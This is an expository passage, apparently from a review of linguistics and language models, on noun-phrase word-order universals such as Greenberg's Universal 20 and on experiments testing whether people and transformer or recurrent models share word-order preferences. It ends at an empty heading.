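| houses these three red | few | 8 | 93 |
| red houses these three | very few | 5 | 21 |
| three houses these red | none | 5 | none |
| these red three houses | none | 3 | none |
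| three these red houses | none | 2 | none |
| houses three these red | none | 1 | none |

The remaining six orders are missing from both samples. Four begin with "red": "red these three houses", "red three these houses", "red these houses three" and "red three houses these". The other two are "three red these houses" and "three these houses red".

The first eight orders in the table match the way the meanings combine. "Red" describes the houses, "three" counts the red houses, and "these" points to the group of three red houses. In each order, "red" comes directly before or after "houses", "three" comes directly before or after that pair, and "these" comes before or after all three words. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scope-matching orders, which linguists usually call homomorphic. They make up a third of the possible orders, but 480 of Dryer's 576 languages (83%) use one of them. The share is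 still 73% after Dryer's adjustment for languages that are related or in contact.

Greenberg's wording covers slightly more of the sample, 510 languages, because it also allows orders such as Kikuyu's "houses these three red". Placing the demonstrative next to the noun does not match scope, yet Kikuyu-speaking children acquire this order. Orders like this are therefore rare but possible. The dispute is over the orders at the bottom of the table and the six missing from it.

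### One underlying order

Cinque proposes that every language builds the noun phrase in the order demonstrative, numeral, adjective, noun, as in "these three red houses". In his account, the other orders found in languages arise when the noun moves to the left, either alone or together with neighbouring words. A modifier can move only together with the noun.

| What the noun does | Steps | Where it can end |
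|---|---|---|
| Stays put | | these three red houses |
| Moves alone | these three houses red → these houses three red | houses these three red |
| Carries along the words it has passed | these three [houses red] → these [houses red] three | houses red three these |
| Carries along the word in front of it | these three [red houses] | these red houses three |

The noun can stop after any step and can switch from one way of moving to another. Together these options produce exactly the 14 orders that Cinque found.

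They also rule out the other ten orders. "Red" starts out to the right of "three" and can get in front of it only if the noun carries it there. The noun must then also precede "three", which excludes "these red three houses". The same reasoning excludes seven more orders, including "red these three houses". The last two, "three houses these red" and "houses three these red", are excluded because "red" sits inside the group that "three" belongs to in the underlying structure, so the noun cannot carry "three" past "these" and leave "red" behind.

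Cinque uses the same theory to explain why some orders are more common than others. He treats certain moves as unusual, so an order that needs two of them should be rarer than one that needs none. To support this ranking, he points to English questions, where "Whose pictures did you see?" sounds better than "Pictures of who did you see?" The ranking fits the two most common orders, which need no unusual moves. It fits "three houses red these" badly, because that order needs two unusual moves but is the third most common in both samples. Cinque acknowledged this order as a possible exception in 2005.

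### Several preferences

Dryer does without an underlying order. He proposes five preferences about the visible order of the words, and the more of them an order satisfies, the commoner it should be. Cinque lists them in his 2025 reply:

1. The adjective and the numeral stand closer to the noun than a demonstrative on the same side.
2. The adjective stands closer to the noun than a numeral on the same side.
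3. The first two preferences are stronger before the noun than after it, and languages break them only after it.
4. If the adjective comes before the noun, so do the demonstrative and the numeral.
5. All three modifiers stand on the same side of the noun.

"Houses red three these" satisfies all of these preferences and occurs in 182 languages. "These three houses red" breaks only the fifth and occurs in 40 languages. "These red houses three" breaks the fourth and fifth and occurs in 12. "Houses these three red" keeps its modifiers on one side of the noun but breaks the first two preferences, and it occurs in 8. The third preference is slightly too strong, since five languages in Dryer's own sample have "these red three houses" or "three these red houses".

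Cinque objects that the preferences merely restate the facts and, as preferences, rule nothing out. He also objects that they apply only to these four kinds of word, although other parts of grammar show the same asymmetry. English has "beautiful big red ball", Indonesian has "ball red big beautiful" and Maltese has "ball beautiful big red", but no known language has "red big beautiful ball". Some adverbs behave the same way around the verb. In all these cases, the words have a single order before the head and several possible orders after it. Noun movement explains this because words before an unmoved noun must keep their original order.

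The objection about scope applies more to Dryer's wording than to his idea. A general preference for keeping words with closely connected meanings together would also cover adjectives and adverbs, but it would not explain why languages violate that preference only after the head.

Dryer reports four orders that Cinque rejects, and whether any order is impossible depends largely on these four. Only 11 languages in the sample, under 2%, have them. Cinque argues that these languages also have other orders that his theory allows. Much of the difficulty is in identifying adjectives, because a word translated as "red" may belong to a relative clause, as in "three houses these that are red", and so not count as an adjective in the order. Numerals can raise a similar problem. The University of Konstanz's archive of language universals lists Old Egyptian as a possible example of "three these houses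 red", but the numeral may have been the main word of the phrase, with the counted noun added after it as an explanation.

Counts alone are unlikely to show whether an unattested order is impossible or just rare. They fall gradually from 182 languages to 1, with no visible break separating rare orders from impossible ones. If an order occurs in one language out of a thousand, a sample of 576 languages will miss it more than half the time. Cinque's sample is larger, so chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of the orders he rejects, but he also decided which orders in it counted as normal.

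### The noun at the edge

Dryer's fifth preference seems to conflict with locality, the bias that GPT-2 showed most consistently in the experiments on shuffled text. Ferrer-i-Cancho adds up the distances between the noun and its three modifiers. The total is 6 (1 + 2 + 3) if the noun comes first or last and 4 (1 + 1 + 2) if it is in either middle position. A language that minimised distance would put the noun in the middle, but 64% of Dryer's languages put it first or last, compared with 50% expected by chance. Adjusting for related and neighbouring languages lowers the figure to about 57%, still significantly above chance.

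Ferrer-i-Cancho attributes this to predictability. Putting the noun last makes it easier to predict, because the listener has already heard all its modifiers, and putting it first makes the modifiers easier to predict. In a phrase of four short words, the extra distance between the noun and its modifiers adds little memory load. The account explains the position of the noun but not the order of the modifiers. Only two of the eight scope-matching orders have the noun at an edge, although these are the two most common orders overall.

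### Two orders that cannot be built

Mark Steedman (2020), in *A Formal Universal of Natural Language Grammar*, excludes only two of the 24 orders. He works in combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which each word specifies what it needs to combine with. "These" needs a phrase with a numeral, "three" needs a phrase that may contain an adjective, and "red" needs a noun. Number the words by what they need:

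these = 1, three = 2, red = 3, houses = 4

Words or groups can combine only if they are next to each other and their numbers are consecutive. "Red" and "houses" can combine because "houses" supplies what "red" requires. "These" and "three" can combine even before the noun is added, because "three" will supply what "these" requires once "three" has its noun. "These" and "houses" cannot combine because their numbers are not consecutive.

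In "red houses these three" (3 4 1 2), "red" combines with "houses" and "these" with "three", and then the two pairs combine. This order works although it does not match scope. In "red these houses three" (3 1 4 2), no two neighbouring words have consecutive numbers, so nothing can combine. The same is true of "three houses these red" (2 4 1 3). Every other order has at least one pair of neighbouring words with consecutive numbers. Once that pair has combined, three pieces remain, and three pieces can combine whatever their order.

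The theory rules out a larger share of orders as phrases get longer. It allows 22 of the 24 orders of four words, but only 90 of 120 for five and 394 of 720 for six. *Formal Basis of a Language Universal* (Stanojević and Steedman, 2021) describes these as exactly the orders that such grammars can express.

Steedman takes seven of his attested orders from a 2012 study of Shupamem, a language with about 200,000 speakers that allows 19 of the 24 orders. Speakers use some of them only for emphasis or contrast. Cinque would not count those as evidence about normal word order, but Steedman counts them. The seven orders bring Cinque's total of 14 to 21, and the three that remain unattested include both of the orders that Steedman's theory excludes. If those three were chosen at random, the chance of including both would be 1 in 92.

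Dryer, however, reports five languages with "three houses these red". Steedman replies that in most of them the adjective seems to be a separate phrase or a relative clause. In Yapese it carries a relative marker, and a grammar of Kilivila gives "these two beautiful girls" in the same order as English. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because any counterexample could contain a disguised relative clause. If we accepted every reported order, only "red these houses three" would be missing.

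The three accounts disagree about what a child could learn. Cinque holds that ten orders cannot be the normal order of a language, and Steedman holds that two are impossible in any use. Dryer's preferences imply only that some orders are less likely. No experiment has tested this in children, but a simpler test has measured adults' preference for scope-matching orders.

### Learners who had seen only one modifier

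In *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency* (2014), Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers part of an invented language. Participants saw an English phrase such as "blue vases" or "these shoes" and heard a translation with the modifier after the noun ("vases blue", "shoes these"). Every phrase had only one modifier, so the lessons contained no evidence about how to order two. Participants then had to choose a translation for phrases such as "these blue vases":

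| Option | Order of the modifiers | Matches scope? |
|---|---|---|
| vases these blue | The same as in English | No |
| vases blue these | The reverse of English | Yes |

English speakers often hear "these" before an adjective and almost never after one. A learner who copied that order into a language where the noun comes first would choose "vases these blue". Participants consistently chose "vases blue these", which keeps the adjective next to the noun. This preference was strongest when a demonstrative was combined with an adjective. So people filled the gap in their evidence with a rule about which words belong together, much as children do with English questions.

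One objection is that English itself matches scope, so participants could have learned from it that adjectives belong next to nouns and applied this to the new language. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020), in *From the world to word order*, tried to avoid this problem by asking English speakers who knew no sign language to describe pictures using only their hands. Each picture showed four or five squares or triangles, striped or spotted, on a screen that was either near or at arm's length. Participants had to convey the object, number, property and location, with location standing in for the demonstrative.

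Only 2% of the gesture sequences from the 16 participants failed to match scope, and another 11% were ambiguous. If people had arranged the four gestures at random, two thirds of the sequences would have failed to match. The most common sequences were the equivalents of "these four squares spotted" and "these squares spotted four", neither of which is the English order. The participants are therefore unlikely to have simply copied English, but they may have followed a more abstract habit of keeping properties next to objects.

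A better test is to use people whose native language has an order that does not match scope. Such languages are fairly rare, and many of their speakers also know a language that does match. Alexander Martin, Adger and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *A Universal Cognitive Bias in Word Order* with speakers of Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language of Kenya. The speakers also preferred scope-matching orders, which is good evidence that the preference does not depend on having a native language that follows it. It is only a preference, however, since children acquire Kîîtharaka, whose order violates it.

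### Red wine and two eyes

A preference for matching scope requires learners to know that "red" combines with "houses" before "three" does. Some linguists think this knowledge is innate, but Culbertson and colleagues propose that people could learn it by observing the world. Wine is typically red or white, and Dalmatians are spotted, but few objects come in a typical number, and almost none are typically near the speaker or far away. If people notice that objects are associated most strongly with their properties, then with their number and least with their location, they already have the scope hierarchy.

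The measure they use is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they combined freely:

PMI = log₂ [ P(noun, modifier) / (P(noun) × P(modifier)) ]

In an invented corpus of 2,011 phrases, "red wine" occurs 1,000 times, "spotted dog" 1,000 times, "red dog" 10 times and "spotted wine" once. The probability of "red wine" is 0.497, but it would be 0.502 × 0.498 = 0.25 if adjective and noun were independent. The pair is therefore about twice as common as expected, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about 1 bit. The PMI of "spotted wine" is about −9 bits.

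Culbertson and colleagues calculated the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between nouns and their modifiers in corpora of 25 languages. It was highest for adjectives, lower for numerals and lowest for demonstratives. The same measure predicts an order among adjectives. Colour and texture adjectives are more closely associated with nouns than size adjectives are, and English speakers say "small green vase" rather than "green small vase". The words that predict the noun best stand closest to it, which is information locality within the noun phrase.

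In a second gesture experiment with 39 participants, some described striped or spotted toothbrushes and pencils, and others described large or small ones. If PMI matters, participants should place size next to the object less reliably than texture. Gesture sequences did not match scope in 25% of cases for size and 11% for texture. In the most common violation, participants gestured the number closer to the object than the size, as predicted. But the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.03) only after the researchers added the data from the first experiment. Some participants also used the English order this time, which weakens the case that gestures are independent of the native language.

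Pointwise mutual information (PMI) cannot determine word order phrase by phrase. The word "eyes" is associated more strongly with "two" than with any colour, yet English speakers say "two blue eyes" and not "blue two eyes". Culbertson and colleagues conclude that learners generalise over whole categories of words, because choosing an order for each phrase separately would be too demanding.

### Models that never saw two modifiers

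Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, adapted the Culbertson and Adger experiment for language models. They started with about 6 million sentences from English Wikipedia and removed the 148,367 in which a noun had more than one of the three kinds of modifier. They then put back versions of these sentences with one modifier per noun, so that "these three houses" became "these houses" in one version and "three houses" in another. The models therefore saw all three kinds of modifier but never two on the same noun.

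They trained transformers of three sizes, five models of each, on 100 million tokens. For the test, they took 150 noun phrases with two modifiers, 50 for each pair of types, and compared the log probability of the English order with that of the swapped order:

preference = log P(these three houses) − log P(three these houses)

Both probabilities depend on the preceding words of the sentence. A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to the scope-matching order, and guessing would produce a positive value half of the time.

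| Model size | Scope-matching order preferred, all pairs | Demonstrative and numeral only | Average preference, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million weights | 76.0% | 94% | 1.12 |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% | 1.11 |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% | 0.87 |

Models of all three sizes scored clearly above chance. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that a learner does not need strong innate constraints to develop this preference. The differences between sizes were not significant overall, and they would be weak evidence about the effect of scale anyway, because the larger models were no better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text rose slightly with size, from 86.95 to 88.46.

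People show the strongest preference when a demonstrative is paired with an adjective, but the models were weakest on that pair. The smallest model got 94% of the demonstrative-numeral items correct and 76% overall, so it must have averaged 67% on the other two pairs. Frequency does not explain the models' pattern. The training text had about 4.2 million noun phrases with an adjective and 1.3 million with a numeral, but only 124,000 with a demonstrative.

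### What the models could have used instead

The test is also easier than the human one. Culbertson and Adger put the modifiers after the noun, where copying the English sequence and matching scope give opposite answers. In the English phrases given to the models, both modifiers come before the noun, so the two strategies give the same answer. A model that had learned only that demonstratives come early in a phrase would pass without having learned which words combine first.

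The training text still contained evidence for such a rule. The filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the three houses" and "the red houses" stayed in. A model could learn that "these" appears in the same places as "the" and therefore comes first. This can't be the full explanation, because it also predicts a strong preference for "these red houses", which was the models' weakest pair. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for other clues and found no phrases such as "those two were very fast", in which a demonstrative modifies a numeral. Numerals and adjectives sometimes followed the noun, as in "step 5", but demonstratives never did. However, this would also favour both pairs that include a demonstrative.

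An experiment closer to the human one would train a model on ordinary English and then on text with a single modifier after each noun ("houses red", "houses these"). It would then test whether the model prefers "houses red these" or "houses these red". A model that preferred the first would be following scope rather than English word order, as people did.

### Testing the co-occurrence explanation

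Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tested whether PMI explains the models' choices. In their training text, PMI averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, the same ranking that Culbertson and colleagues had found. If the models relied on PMI, they should have preferred the English order more often in test phrases where the modifier nearer the noun in that order also had the higher PMI. But PMI agreed with the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time, and the correlations were close to zero and slightly negative.

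That is convincing evidence against a model that decides phrase by phrase, but Culbertson and colleagues had already rejected phrase-by-phrase decisions for people because of cases like "two blue eyes". Their proposal is about categories, and the averages allow a rough test of it. If a wider gap in PMI leads to a stronger preference, the preference should be strongest for demonstrative and adjective (a gap of 2.42), then demonstrative and numeral (1.77), then numeral and adjective (0.65). People do show the strongest preference for demonstrative and adjective, but the models showed the weakest preference for that pair, so the category version seems to fail for the models too.

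Here people and models reach the same order, apparently for different reasons, and locality does not obviously help. The evidence so far comes only from English. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest checking next whether the models represent the link between each noun and its modifier.

### Perplexity and generalisation

In *Anything Goes?*, a Georgetown group trained GPT-2 small on shuffled languages and also on text in which noun phrases ordered the demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun in different ways, some attested and some not. Perplexity did not distinguish the attested orders from the unattested ones, but a test of generalisation did. The group concluded that GPT-2 has some human-like biases, but weaker ones than people have.

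Perplexity probably had little chance of showing a difference. In the Wikipedia text that Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used, only about 2.5% of sentences contained a noun with two or more of these modifiers, so the rule for ordering them affects very few tokens. Reordering four neighbouring words also moves each word at most three places, which keeps related words much closer together than shuffling a whole sentence does. A consistent order is therefore easy to learn from examples, whether or not any language uses it.

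The generalisation test more closely resembles the experiment by Culbertson and Adger, who also tested which order learners prefer without direct evidence. The test does not show whether any of the six missing orders is impossible.

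## Word orders that are rare but possible

The mixed word orders in this section are rare, but they all have native speakers. Persian speakers put the verb after its object, as Japanese speakers do, but use prepositions, as English speakers do. Few languages combine the two. A language model that did worse on Persian-like orders than on consistent ones would match a human preference, or at least a pattern in the history of human languages. It is hard to know how much worse to expect the model to do.

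### Consistent languages and mixed ones

English and Japanese are both harmonic languages, but English generally puts heads first and Japanese puts them last.

| Head and dependent | English | Japanese order, in English words |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | eat fish | fish eat |
| Adposition (preposition or postposition) and noun phrase | in Rome | Rome in |
| Auxiliary and verb | will eat | eat will |
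| Copula (a linking verb such as "is") and description | is big | big is |
| Noun and genitive | roof of house | house of roof |

English isn't perfectly consistent. It puts adjectives before nouns, and it also allows "the house's roof", which follows the Japanese pattern.

Greenberg's 1963 survey of 30 languages also proposed many links between word orders. According to his fourth universal, languages with subject-object-verb (SOV) order have postpositions far more often than chance would predict. Languages with subject-verb-object (SVO) order overwhelmingly have prepositions. In 1992 Dryer used a sample of 625 languages to list the pairs of elements whose order tends to follow that of verb and object. Linguists still disagree about what general rule explains these pairs.

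Mixed word orders may be rare because learners prefer simple grammars. They can also be hard to process. In a language with objects before verbs and relative clauses after nouns, "I saw the man who sold the car" becomes "I the man who the car sold saw", and the listener has to hold "I" and "the man" in memory until the verbs come. Language change could be another cause. Adpositions often develop from verbs, so a verb meaning "give" may come to mean "for". If verbs precede their objects, "give John" becomes "for John", and the new word is a preposition. Verbs and adpositions would then both precede their nouns, even if no child preferred that harmony.

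### How many languages a universal needs

Suppose that a word order would turn up in a proportion *p* of all possible languages. The probability that a sample of *n* independent languages contains no example is:

P(no example) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of languages have a given word order, a sample needs 299 independent languages for the chance of missing that order to fall below 5%. If 0.1% have it, the sample needs 2,995. Linguists have described thousands of languages, but these belong to only a few hundred families, and languages within a family are not independent. Counting can therefore show that an order is rarer than about one in a hundred, but it can hardly show that an order is rarer than one in a thousand, and no sample can show that the rate is exactly zero.

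Claims about tendencies are easier to support. Dryer (1998), in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals*, argued for generalisations that hold for most languages over those that hold for all. But shared ancestry can create false tendencies. If 20 languages descend from an ancestor with SOV order and postpositions, and another 20 from an ancestor with SVO order and prepositions, the correlation is perfect across all 40. Yet it rests on only two independent cases, which could easily match by chance.

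### Which universals survive

*Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tests 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". It uses Grambank, a database of grammatical features in 2,430 languages, and typically has data on about 1,700 languages for each universal.

They first checked whether X and Y go together. Ignoring ancestry and geography, they found support for 174 of the 191. When they accounted for how closely the languages are related and how near each other their speakers live, the number fell to 89. Almost half of the apparent successes therefore came from languages inheriting or borrowing the same features.

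Verkerk and colleagues then tested each of these 89 universals by comparing two accounts of how features X and Y changed along the family tree of the world's languages. Either X and Y changed independently, or a change in one depended on the state of the other. They accepted a universal only if the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one account predicts the data, was reliably above 10. Sixty universals met this threshold, which requires the data to be at least 22,000 times as probable under the account in which the changes were linked.

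| Type of universal | Example | Tested | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word order implies another | SOV order implies postpositions | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Word order and another part of grammar | Verb-initial order and a type of case marking | 72 | 8 (11%) |
| A rarer feature implies a commoner one | A special form for two things implies a plural | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Other | Agreement on possessed nouns implies agreement on verbs | 24 | 4 (17%) |

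Greenberg's universal about SOV order and postpositions is among the best supported, as is the claim that languages with numerals after the noun also have adjectives after it. None of the 89 universals predicts prepositions from verb-object order, although some predict the position of genitives and relative clauses from it. Such a universal may have failed the first test, or the archive that supplied the universals may not have contained it in a testable form.

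Among the word-order universals that passed, languages also tended to change towards harmonic combinations faster than towards mixed ones. This makes a common pressure a more likely explanation than an accident of a few families, but, as Verkerk and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't identify the pressure. Learners' preferences, memory limits and the development of prepositions from verbs could all push languages the same way.

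### What people prefer to learn

Experiments on people can test the first of these causes separately. Xu and colleagues cite work in which Jennifer Culbertson, Paul Smolensky and Géraldine Legendre (2012) found a preference for harmonic orders in English-speaking adults, and Culbertson and Elissa Newport (2015) found one in children. The participants learned small invented languages that mixed several orders, much as a language does while it is changing. The researchers tested whether learners made the mixture more regular, and whether they did so more readily when the result was harmonic. This method can reveal a preference for harmony even if everyone can learn the mixed system.

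The child result is especially useful because the brain-scanning experiments on count-based rules included only adults. English speakers might prefer harmony because adjectives and numerals both precede the noun in English. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, since Culbertson and others later found the same preference in native speakers of languages with non-harmonic orders.

These experiments mostly concern adjectives and numerals, so harmony there means putting both on the same side of the noun. The scope-matching preference in the previous section is instead about which modifier stands closer to the noun. Most of the model experiments use contrasts involving verbs, prepositions and clauses, so if people and models agreed, they would share a general preference for consistency. No one seems to have tested both on the same mixed language.

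### English and Japanese with one order changed

Xu and colleagues made altered versions of English and Japanese Wikipedia text, each with one of the five pairs in the table above swapped. They used a parser to find the phrases to swap. In one English version, "in the house" becomes "the house in". In another, "he was active in the student wing" becomes "he active in the student wing was". Each version contained 100 million words. The researchers trained GPT-2 small and a model that fills in missing words, with three runs of each, and compared them with models trained on unswapped text.

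Using both English and Japanese helps distinguish a preference for harmony from a preference for putting heads first. If a model preferred heads first, altering English would make it harder for the model, but altering Japanese would make it easier. If the model preferred harmony, both altered languages should be harder. The table shows how many of the five altered versions were significantly harder than the real language.

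| Measure | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Perplexity throughout training | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Choosing the correct order of the swapped pair | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last measure gives the strongest support for a harmonic bias. The models had to assign a higher probability to a sentence with the right order for their own language than to the same sentence with the wrong order. All of them did far better than chance, so they learned the mixed orders, but models trained on the real language usually did better. On general tests of grammar, which covered many constructions besides the swapped one, models trained on six of the ten altered versions did significantly worse.

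At the end of training, Xu and colleagues compared six pairs of models. With so few pairs, the usual two-sided version of their test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.03. It reaches that value only if all six differences go the same way, so it could easily miss a small effect. The comparisons across training used 72 scores, but these were twelve from each of the same six runs. Some of the resulting *p*-values were below 10⁻¹², which greatly overstates the evidence, for the same reason as in Wang and Ma's experiment. GPT-2 did almost as well on some altered versions as on the real language, so the bias isn't equally strong in the two kinds of model.

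Parser errors are a more serious problem, because they make the altered text noisier than the original. In English, about 96% of the auxiliary swaps were correct, but only 74% of the verb-object swaps were. The verb-object versions also had the highest perplexities. Xu and colleagues concede that noise might explain some or all of their results, but point out that most altered versions were about as predictable as the originals, which one would not expect from very noisy text.

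A further control could separate the two explanations. Swapping all five pairs in English would produce a consistently head-final language with at least as many parser errors as any single swap. If models learned that version more easily than the mixed ones, parser errors could not explain the difference.

### Common orders and limited memory

Another approach avoids parser errors by generating every sentence from an artificial grammar. *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) uses 64 languages that differ only in six word-order choices, such as whether the object precedes the verb and whether relative clauses precede the noun. A sentence keeps the same probability when its words are reordered from one language to another, so a perfect learner would do equally well on all 64.

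Their explicit linking hypothesis was that word orders that are easier to process should be more common, and that perplexity measures how hard an order is to process. They then calculated the correlation between each order's frequency, estimated from 1,616 real languages, and how well a model predicted it. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictability rose exactly in line with frequency.

Most of the 23 types of model did better than chance. The best matches generally came from models that predicted the structure of a sentence along with its words, and that added a phrase to that structure only after processing the phrase's first part. Kuribayashi and colleagues expected models with weaker memory to match the world's languages better too. This held for most groups of models, but the overall effect was statistically significant only when the researchers left out one family of structure-predicting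 models.

Even the better models did not reproduce the ranking of the basic orders by frequency. SVO is one of the most common orders in the world and object-verb-subject (OVS) is one of the rarest, yet the models predicted OVS languages well and SVO languages badly. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people prefer to first mention whoever performs an action, a preference that models may not learn from text prediction alone. None of the 64 languages could have verb-subject-object (VSO) order, because the grammar always kept the verb next to its object.

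El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, built 96 languages that cover all six basic orders. They also changed the test by training the networks on sentences of three to eight words and testing them on longer ones, just as children must understand sentences longer than most of those they have heard. The table gives the correlation between how common an order is and how well a network predicted it. Positive numbers mean that common orders were easier.

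| Network | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The simple recurrent network has the weakest memory because it lacks the LSTM's gates. It showed no human-like preference on sentences of familiar length but the strongest preference on the longest sentences. The transformer, which can access every earlier word, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.28 on short sentences that weakened on longer ones. This fits the idea that limited memory helped shape the world's word orders.

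However, a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation between the 96 languages, and some of the remaining variation can be seen in their basic word orders.

| Basic order | Estimated share of languages | Perplexity of the simple recurrent network, 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 91.8 |
| SVO | 23% | 93.2 |
| VSO | 12% | 109.0 |
| VOS | 5% | 114.2 |
| OSV | 4% | 94.6 |
| OVS | 1% | 118.0 |

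Five of the six word orders rank as expected. The exception is object-subject-verb, which the network predicted nearly as well as subject-verb-object although few languages use it. On sentences with one relative clause inside another, El-Naggar and colleagues found no significant link between how well any network predicted a word order and how common that order is. These sentences should strain memory most, so the memory explanation needs better evidence there.

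### Transformers that prefer heads last

Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, extended the artificial approach to 192 languages. They combined the six basic orders with five further choices about where to place object clauses, words like "that", adpositions, adjectives and relative clauses. They trained small GPT-2-style models ten times on each language, using 5 or 10 megabytes of text.

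The models preferred dependents before heads, as in Japanese. Perplexity generally rose with each choice that put the head first, whatever the basic order. Real languages tend to be either consistently head-first or consistently head-last, and people prefer consistency in either direction. A learner with that preference would have the most trouble with languages that mix the two, but these models mostly had the most trouble with consistently head-first languages.

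Relative clauses show the mismatch most clearly. All 16 combinations with the relative clause before the noun were easier for the models than those with the clause after it, by four to seven points of perplexity. Yet placing the clause after the noun is about four times as common in the world's languages. The models also showed no sign of Greenberg's link between SOV order and postpositions, one of the best-supported universals in the analysis by Verkerk and colleagues.

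The ranking of the basic orders depended on the amount of training text. With 5 megabytes, SOV was the easiest and VSO the hardest. With 10 megabytes, the three orders that put the verb before the subject became the easiest, and SVO was the hardest. In subject-first languages, the models preferred head-first order at the start of training, but this preference reversed within about 100 steps. A study that stopped at a different point could have reported a different bias.

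Arzt and colleagues then looked at models that other researchers had each trained on a single real language, using the same four amounts of text for every language. Perplexity isn't comparable between languages, so they used translations of the same sentences and divided the total surprisal in each language by the number of characters in the English version. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

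| Training text | SVO (32 languages) | SOV (22 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 10 MB | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 100 MB | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| 1 GB | 1.32 | 1.45 |

SOV and SVO languages were equally easy to predict at first, but by one gigabyte of training text the SVO languages were about 10% easier, although more of the world's languages are SOV. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to data, because SVO languages such as English and Chinese tend to have more and cleaner text online. Results from models trained on many languages at once support this explanation. Two families of these models did better on SVO languages, but a third, BLOOM, did not, and most of BLOOM's SVO languages are African languages for which it had very little text.

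The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The models in the table had comparable amounts of text in every language, so quantity can't explain their gap. When Arzt and colleagues controlled for word complexity, the resources available for each language and the source of the text, the gap grew only about a fifth less. They suspect finer differences in quality explain the rest, but they had no direct measure of it.

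The altered Japanese of Xu and colleagues is a partial check because it keeps the source text constant. If transformers found verb-object order easier in itself, moving Japanese verbs in front of their objects might have helped. It apparently did not, which favours the data explanation. But the altered Japanese kept its postpositions, and this mix of word orders could have cancelled a gain.

### What artificial languages leave out

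Generated languages let researchers hold everything except word order constant, but they lack most of what makes text predictable. In English, "the dog chased the" makes "cat" much more likely than "theorem". In the languages of Arzt and colleagues, the nouns are invented words, and the grammar samples them by frequency alone, regardless of the verb.

Removing meaning from a language changes which parts of a sentence are hard to predict. In the artificial languages, subjects had the lowest surprisal and verbs the highest, while in real languages the ranking was reversed. A model trained on real text can use the meanings of the other words to narrow down the verb. Word order matters partly because it determines which words are available as clues, so experiments on languages without meaning may lead to wrong conclusions about which orders are easy.

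Each artificial language also has one fixed word order, whereas German speakers put the verb in different places in main and subordinate clauses, and Russian speakers reorder words for emphasis. El-Naggar and colleagues left out verb agreement and tense and gave every word a single grammatical category, so no sentence contained an ambiguous word such as "bark". Altered versions of real text keep these features but add parser errors. Because the two methods have different flaws, a bias that appeared in both would be more convincing than one that appeared in either alone. So far, Xu and colleagues have found some preference for harmony in altered text, and Arzt and colleagues have found a preference for heads last in artificial text.

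### Why the prediction has to be graded

Researchers can test whether a model learns an impossible language at all, but its success with a rare order is not very informative, because children learn rare orders too. A model that could not learn Persian would be less like a person. Even if a model learned rare orders as easily as common ones, the result would be hard to interpret, because harmony might come from the history of prepositions or the demands of conversation rather than from a bias in learners. A useful prediction has to specify how much harder each order should be to learn, and compared with what.

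Kuribayashi and colleagues used frequency to make a prediction of this kind, but raw counts of languages are a poor target. Large families contribute many related languages, and the drop from 174 supported universals to 89 shows how much that can distort a pattern. A model that matched the counts closely could still be matching accidents of history. Better targets would be the strength of each universal after correcting for ancestry and contact, and the size of the preference that children and adults show in experiments.

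Implicational universals also apply in only one direction. "SOV implies postpositions" excludes SOV with prepositions but allows SVO with postpositions. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it predicts that the hardest English version is the one that moves verbs after their objects, because this creates SOV order with prepositions. In Japanese, the hardest should be the version that turns postpositions into prepositions. The verb-object version did tend to be the hardest, but Xu and colleagues describe this as a general tendency and give no sign that Japanese differed. The difficulty seems to depend more on the number and complexity of the swaps than on the universal.

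Word order can be a matter of degree. Gerdes, Kahane and Chen (2021), in *Typometrics*, used parsed text from more than 90 languages to restate word-order universals as quantities. A researcher can measure how often objects follow verbs in a language instead of labelling it "verb-object". An experiment could vary this proportion in a model's training text and check whether the model's output is more consistent than that text, as people's output was in the mixed-language experiments.

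Some linguists would accept these results but consider them irrelevant to the argument about innate grammar. Ziv and colleagues, for instance, leave such tendencies out of that argument. On that view, a model could match the human preference for harmony perfectly and still fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. A model could also reject every count-based rule and have no preference between Persian and Japanese.

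## What learning an impossible language would show about a model

Linguists and cognitive scientists have debated what these experiments mean mainly in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald wrote that language models do not replace linguistic theory but can still teach linguists a lot. The journal printed the article with 25 commentaries and a reply. Several commentators disputed the meaning of the GPT-2 experiments, which Futrell and Mahowald had worked on with Kallini.

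### Two arguments against the models

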